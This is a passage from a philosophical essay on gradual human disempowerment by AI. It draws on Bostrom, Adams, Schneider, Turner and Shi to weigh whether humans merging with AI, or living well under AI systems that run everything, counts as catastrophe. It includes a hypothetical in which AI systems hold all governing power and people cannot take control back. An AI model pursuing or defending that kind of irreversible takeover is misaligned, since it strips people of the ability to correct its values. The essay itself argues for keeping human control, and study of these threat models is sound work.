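People who worry about gradual disempowerment think that losing control would be a catastrophe even if everyone stayed alive. Bostrom's paper contains an argument for this that does not depend on control being valuable in itself. People may be badly mistaken about what makes a future good, so it is useful to preserve their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. An arrangement that looked excellent when people chose it might turn out to be seriously flawed, and by then they might have no way to correct it. He imagines a reliable genie that grants humanity any future it wants, and points out that even a wish everyone agreed on could be dismally flawed.

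Danaher and Petersen unintentionally strengthen this argument. They urge readers to be open to the hivemind because moral views have changed so much. In the late 1700s, for instance, many white European men supported slavery and legal torture. But ending those practices required people who could change laws and institutions. If present moral views also contain errors, a humanity that had given up control could not correct them on its own.

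Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the values built into an AI system are badly wrong, and that this error would waste nine-tenths of the future's value. If nobody could correct it, the expected loss would be 27 per cent. If people kept control and would correct the error in two cases out of three, the loss would fall to 9 per cent. But people in control might also spoil a good arrangement, and if they did so one time in ten, that would add about 6 percentage points (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9). Keeping control would still be better unless people spoiled a good arrangement more than about 29 per cent of the time.

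The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Someone who trusts AI judgement more than human judgement will expect human interference to do more harm than good. They can add that few individuals have much control now, since one voter among millions almost never decides an election. But trusting an AI system's values requires some way to check them, and people who had lost control could not act on what they found.

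Another argument for control draws on the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length. Adams regards the future of humanity as a network of shared projects, such as building a more just society, seeking knowledge and continuing cultural traditions, rather than as a sum of value. These projects matter partly because they connect with what earlier generations did. If AI systems finished them all brilliantly while people watched, people would get the results but lose their part in the work. The objection is weaker against a merger in which people continued some projects themselves, such as raising children or making music.

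### If the merged person is someone else

Both positions assume that people remain themselves after a merger. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that they always would. According to the Library of Congress's Kluge Center (2025), her book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in a shop in 2045 that sells brain upgrades, such as exceptional mathematical ability or access to the thoughts of loved ones. She asks how many upgrades customers could buy before they were no longer themselves.

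In an excerpt in Nautilus, Schneider explains that the answer depends on what a person essentially is. If people are their brains and bodies, replacing the brain with chips would end their lives. If they are patterns of memory, thought and personality, they might survive on a computer, provided the pattern stayed intact. On a third view, the self is an illusion, so there is no self to survive.

Schneider tests the pattern view with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the android but finds himself still in the scanner with his tumour. The android and the man have the same pattern, but they are two people, so having the right pattern is not enough to be Jake. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. This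 correctly identifies the man in the scanner as Jake, but it also means that nobody can survive by having their mind copied to a computer.

A gradual merger would avoid this problem, because there would never be two candidates. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge that moves all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years. They point out that this would still kill the customer if people are essentially their brains. They also argue that a mind can't be a program that moves between machines, because a program is an abstract list of instructions with no place or date, while a mind exists in time and makes things happen. A defender of the idea could answer that a mind is a running program, which does exist at a particular place and time.

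Parfit's view suggests that if identity consists of mental states that overlap to varying degrees, then how much carries over may matter more than whether the merged person is strictly the same person. People already change a great deal between the ages of five and fifty. Schneider can accept that ordinary change preserves enough continuity and still fear that a radical upgrade would not. Asking the upgraded person would not settle the matter, because a conscious copy would also remember being the original.

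Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the dispute over identity, much as drug makers have to disclose medical risks. They also treat whether a person survives and whether consciousness survives as separate questions. Schneider thinks the second may be easier to test. If doctors replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip and the patient reported losing some conscious experience, that would suggest the chip could not support it.

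Schneider's concern applies to implants and uploading, but not to every kind of merger. A person could become a component of Rainey's business without any change to the brain. Where the concern does apply, the survival of humanity is different from the survival of people. Suppose eight billion people bought Merge, and each died in the process and left a successor with the same memories. The population would be the same size, and there might be no loss under Bostrom's definition.

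### Extended by AI or used by it

Two people can depend equally on AI and still be in very different positions. Turner and Schneider give the example of a patient with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a device to remember things. The patient has become dependent on the device if it is only an outside aid, but has arguably gained independence if it has become part of the patient's own thinking. They think which of these is true depends on whether a mind can extend beyond the brain.

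Shi's account of what would make a human and an AI system a single thinker, or "cognitive individual", helps with such cases. The two could become a cognitive individual without becoming an evolutionary individual. Shi sorts relationships between humans and AI into five levels.

| Level | What it involves | Status, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | A person could stop using the AI without changing any mental habits | Current tools |
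| Cognitive scaffolding | AI finds or organises information, while the person supplies goals and judgement | Common |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Each partner's next step regularly depends on the other's | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make later decisions depend on the pair's history, with some mutual correction | Possible |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | The pair jointly remembers and revises its understanding of events in line with human goals | Not established |

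Shi does not expect every relationship to move through these levels in order. A navigation system can become indispensable and still be only a scaffold. To show that a person and an AI had reached the top level, researchers would need evidence that the person's recollections changed the AI's records and that those records changed how the person later remembered or reasoned. The person and the AI would also have to use their joint memories in several areas, such as planning and conversation, while the person kept authorship and control.

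AI extends a person, rather than using them, when the person has control. A doctor who consults an AI system with long-term records of her patients decides what the records are for, and can reject or delete what the system adds. A warehouse worker whose next movement depends on software that responds to the last one may also be at the level of recurrent coupling, but has no say over the goal. Shi recommends designing systems so that people can accept, reject, reinterpret or delete the memories that a machine helps to keep, which would preserve the kind of control the doctor has.

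His scale, however, has no level for a pair that thinks as one but pursues the AI's goals, because the top level requires integration with human goals. Such a pairing would be the most complete way for a person to become a component, and someone using a scale that tracks only closeness might mistake it for the best case.

### A future in which everyone lives well and decides nothing

Suppose that in 2200 eight billion people live long, healthy lives with friends and families. AI systems make the laws, set the budgets and plan how to meet everyone's needs. People choose how to spend their free time, but their choices don't affect how the world is run, and they cannot take back control. They still do some physical work that the AI systems need, so they are components and not simply pets.

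These people do much better than the mitochondrion on the biological measures. They have unbroken descent, a large population and all their genes. They have kept some useful functions but have no influence over the whole, and they probably could not run a civilisation without AI.

Bostrom's definition requires a comparison with what the future could have been. He estimates that biological humans could have at least 10^34 years of life if they spread through the part of the universe they could reach. Eight billion people living this way for a billion years would have 8 × 10^18 years of life, less than a quadrillionth of that. Whether this future was a catastrophe would therefore depend mainly on what the AI systems did elsewhere. If they filled other planets with conscious beings who had good lives, humanity in Bostrom's broad sense might have fulfilled its potential. If they left the rest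 of the universe empty, it would be a catastrophe, even though no human had suffered. This reasoning assumes that the value of lives simply adds up, which Bostrom adopts as a simplification. Someone who rejects that assumption could regard eight billion good lives at a time as a success.

Ord's definition leaves a similar choice. People who liked this life might be in a desired dystopia, but only if losing the ability to make public choices had removed most of the value from their future. That is hard to believe if they have good health, close friendships and absorbing hobbies, unless one thinks, as Adams might, that their descendants should have taken part in great human projects such as justice and science.

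| Standard | Verdict on the example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Descent, copies and genes | Survived | Nothing in the example |
| Functions kept | Partly survived | Losing the remaining work |
| Ability to live alone | Probably lost | Keeping the skills to run a civilisation |
| Influence over the whole | Lost | Regaining a say |
| Bostrom's definition | Undecided | What the AI systems do with the rest of the universe |
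| Ord's definition | Undecided | How much of life's value depends on public choices |
| Gain to the people involved | Acceptable | Whether they agreed to it and could leave |
| Loss of control | Catastrophe | A working way to take control back |
| Schneider's concern about identity | Survived | Replacing parts of people's brains |
| Shi's levels | Used as parts | Human authorship and control |

Giving people a reliable way to take back control would change several of these verdicts, even if they never used it and their daily lives stayed the same. They could correct mistakes they found, and their consent would mean more because they could withdraw it. But they would need to keep practising the skills of government and engineering, or they would soon lose the ability to take back control.
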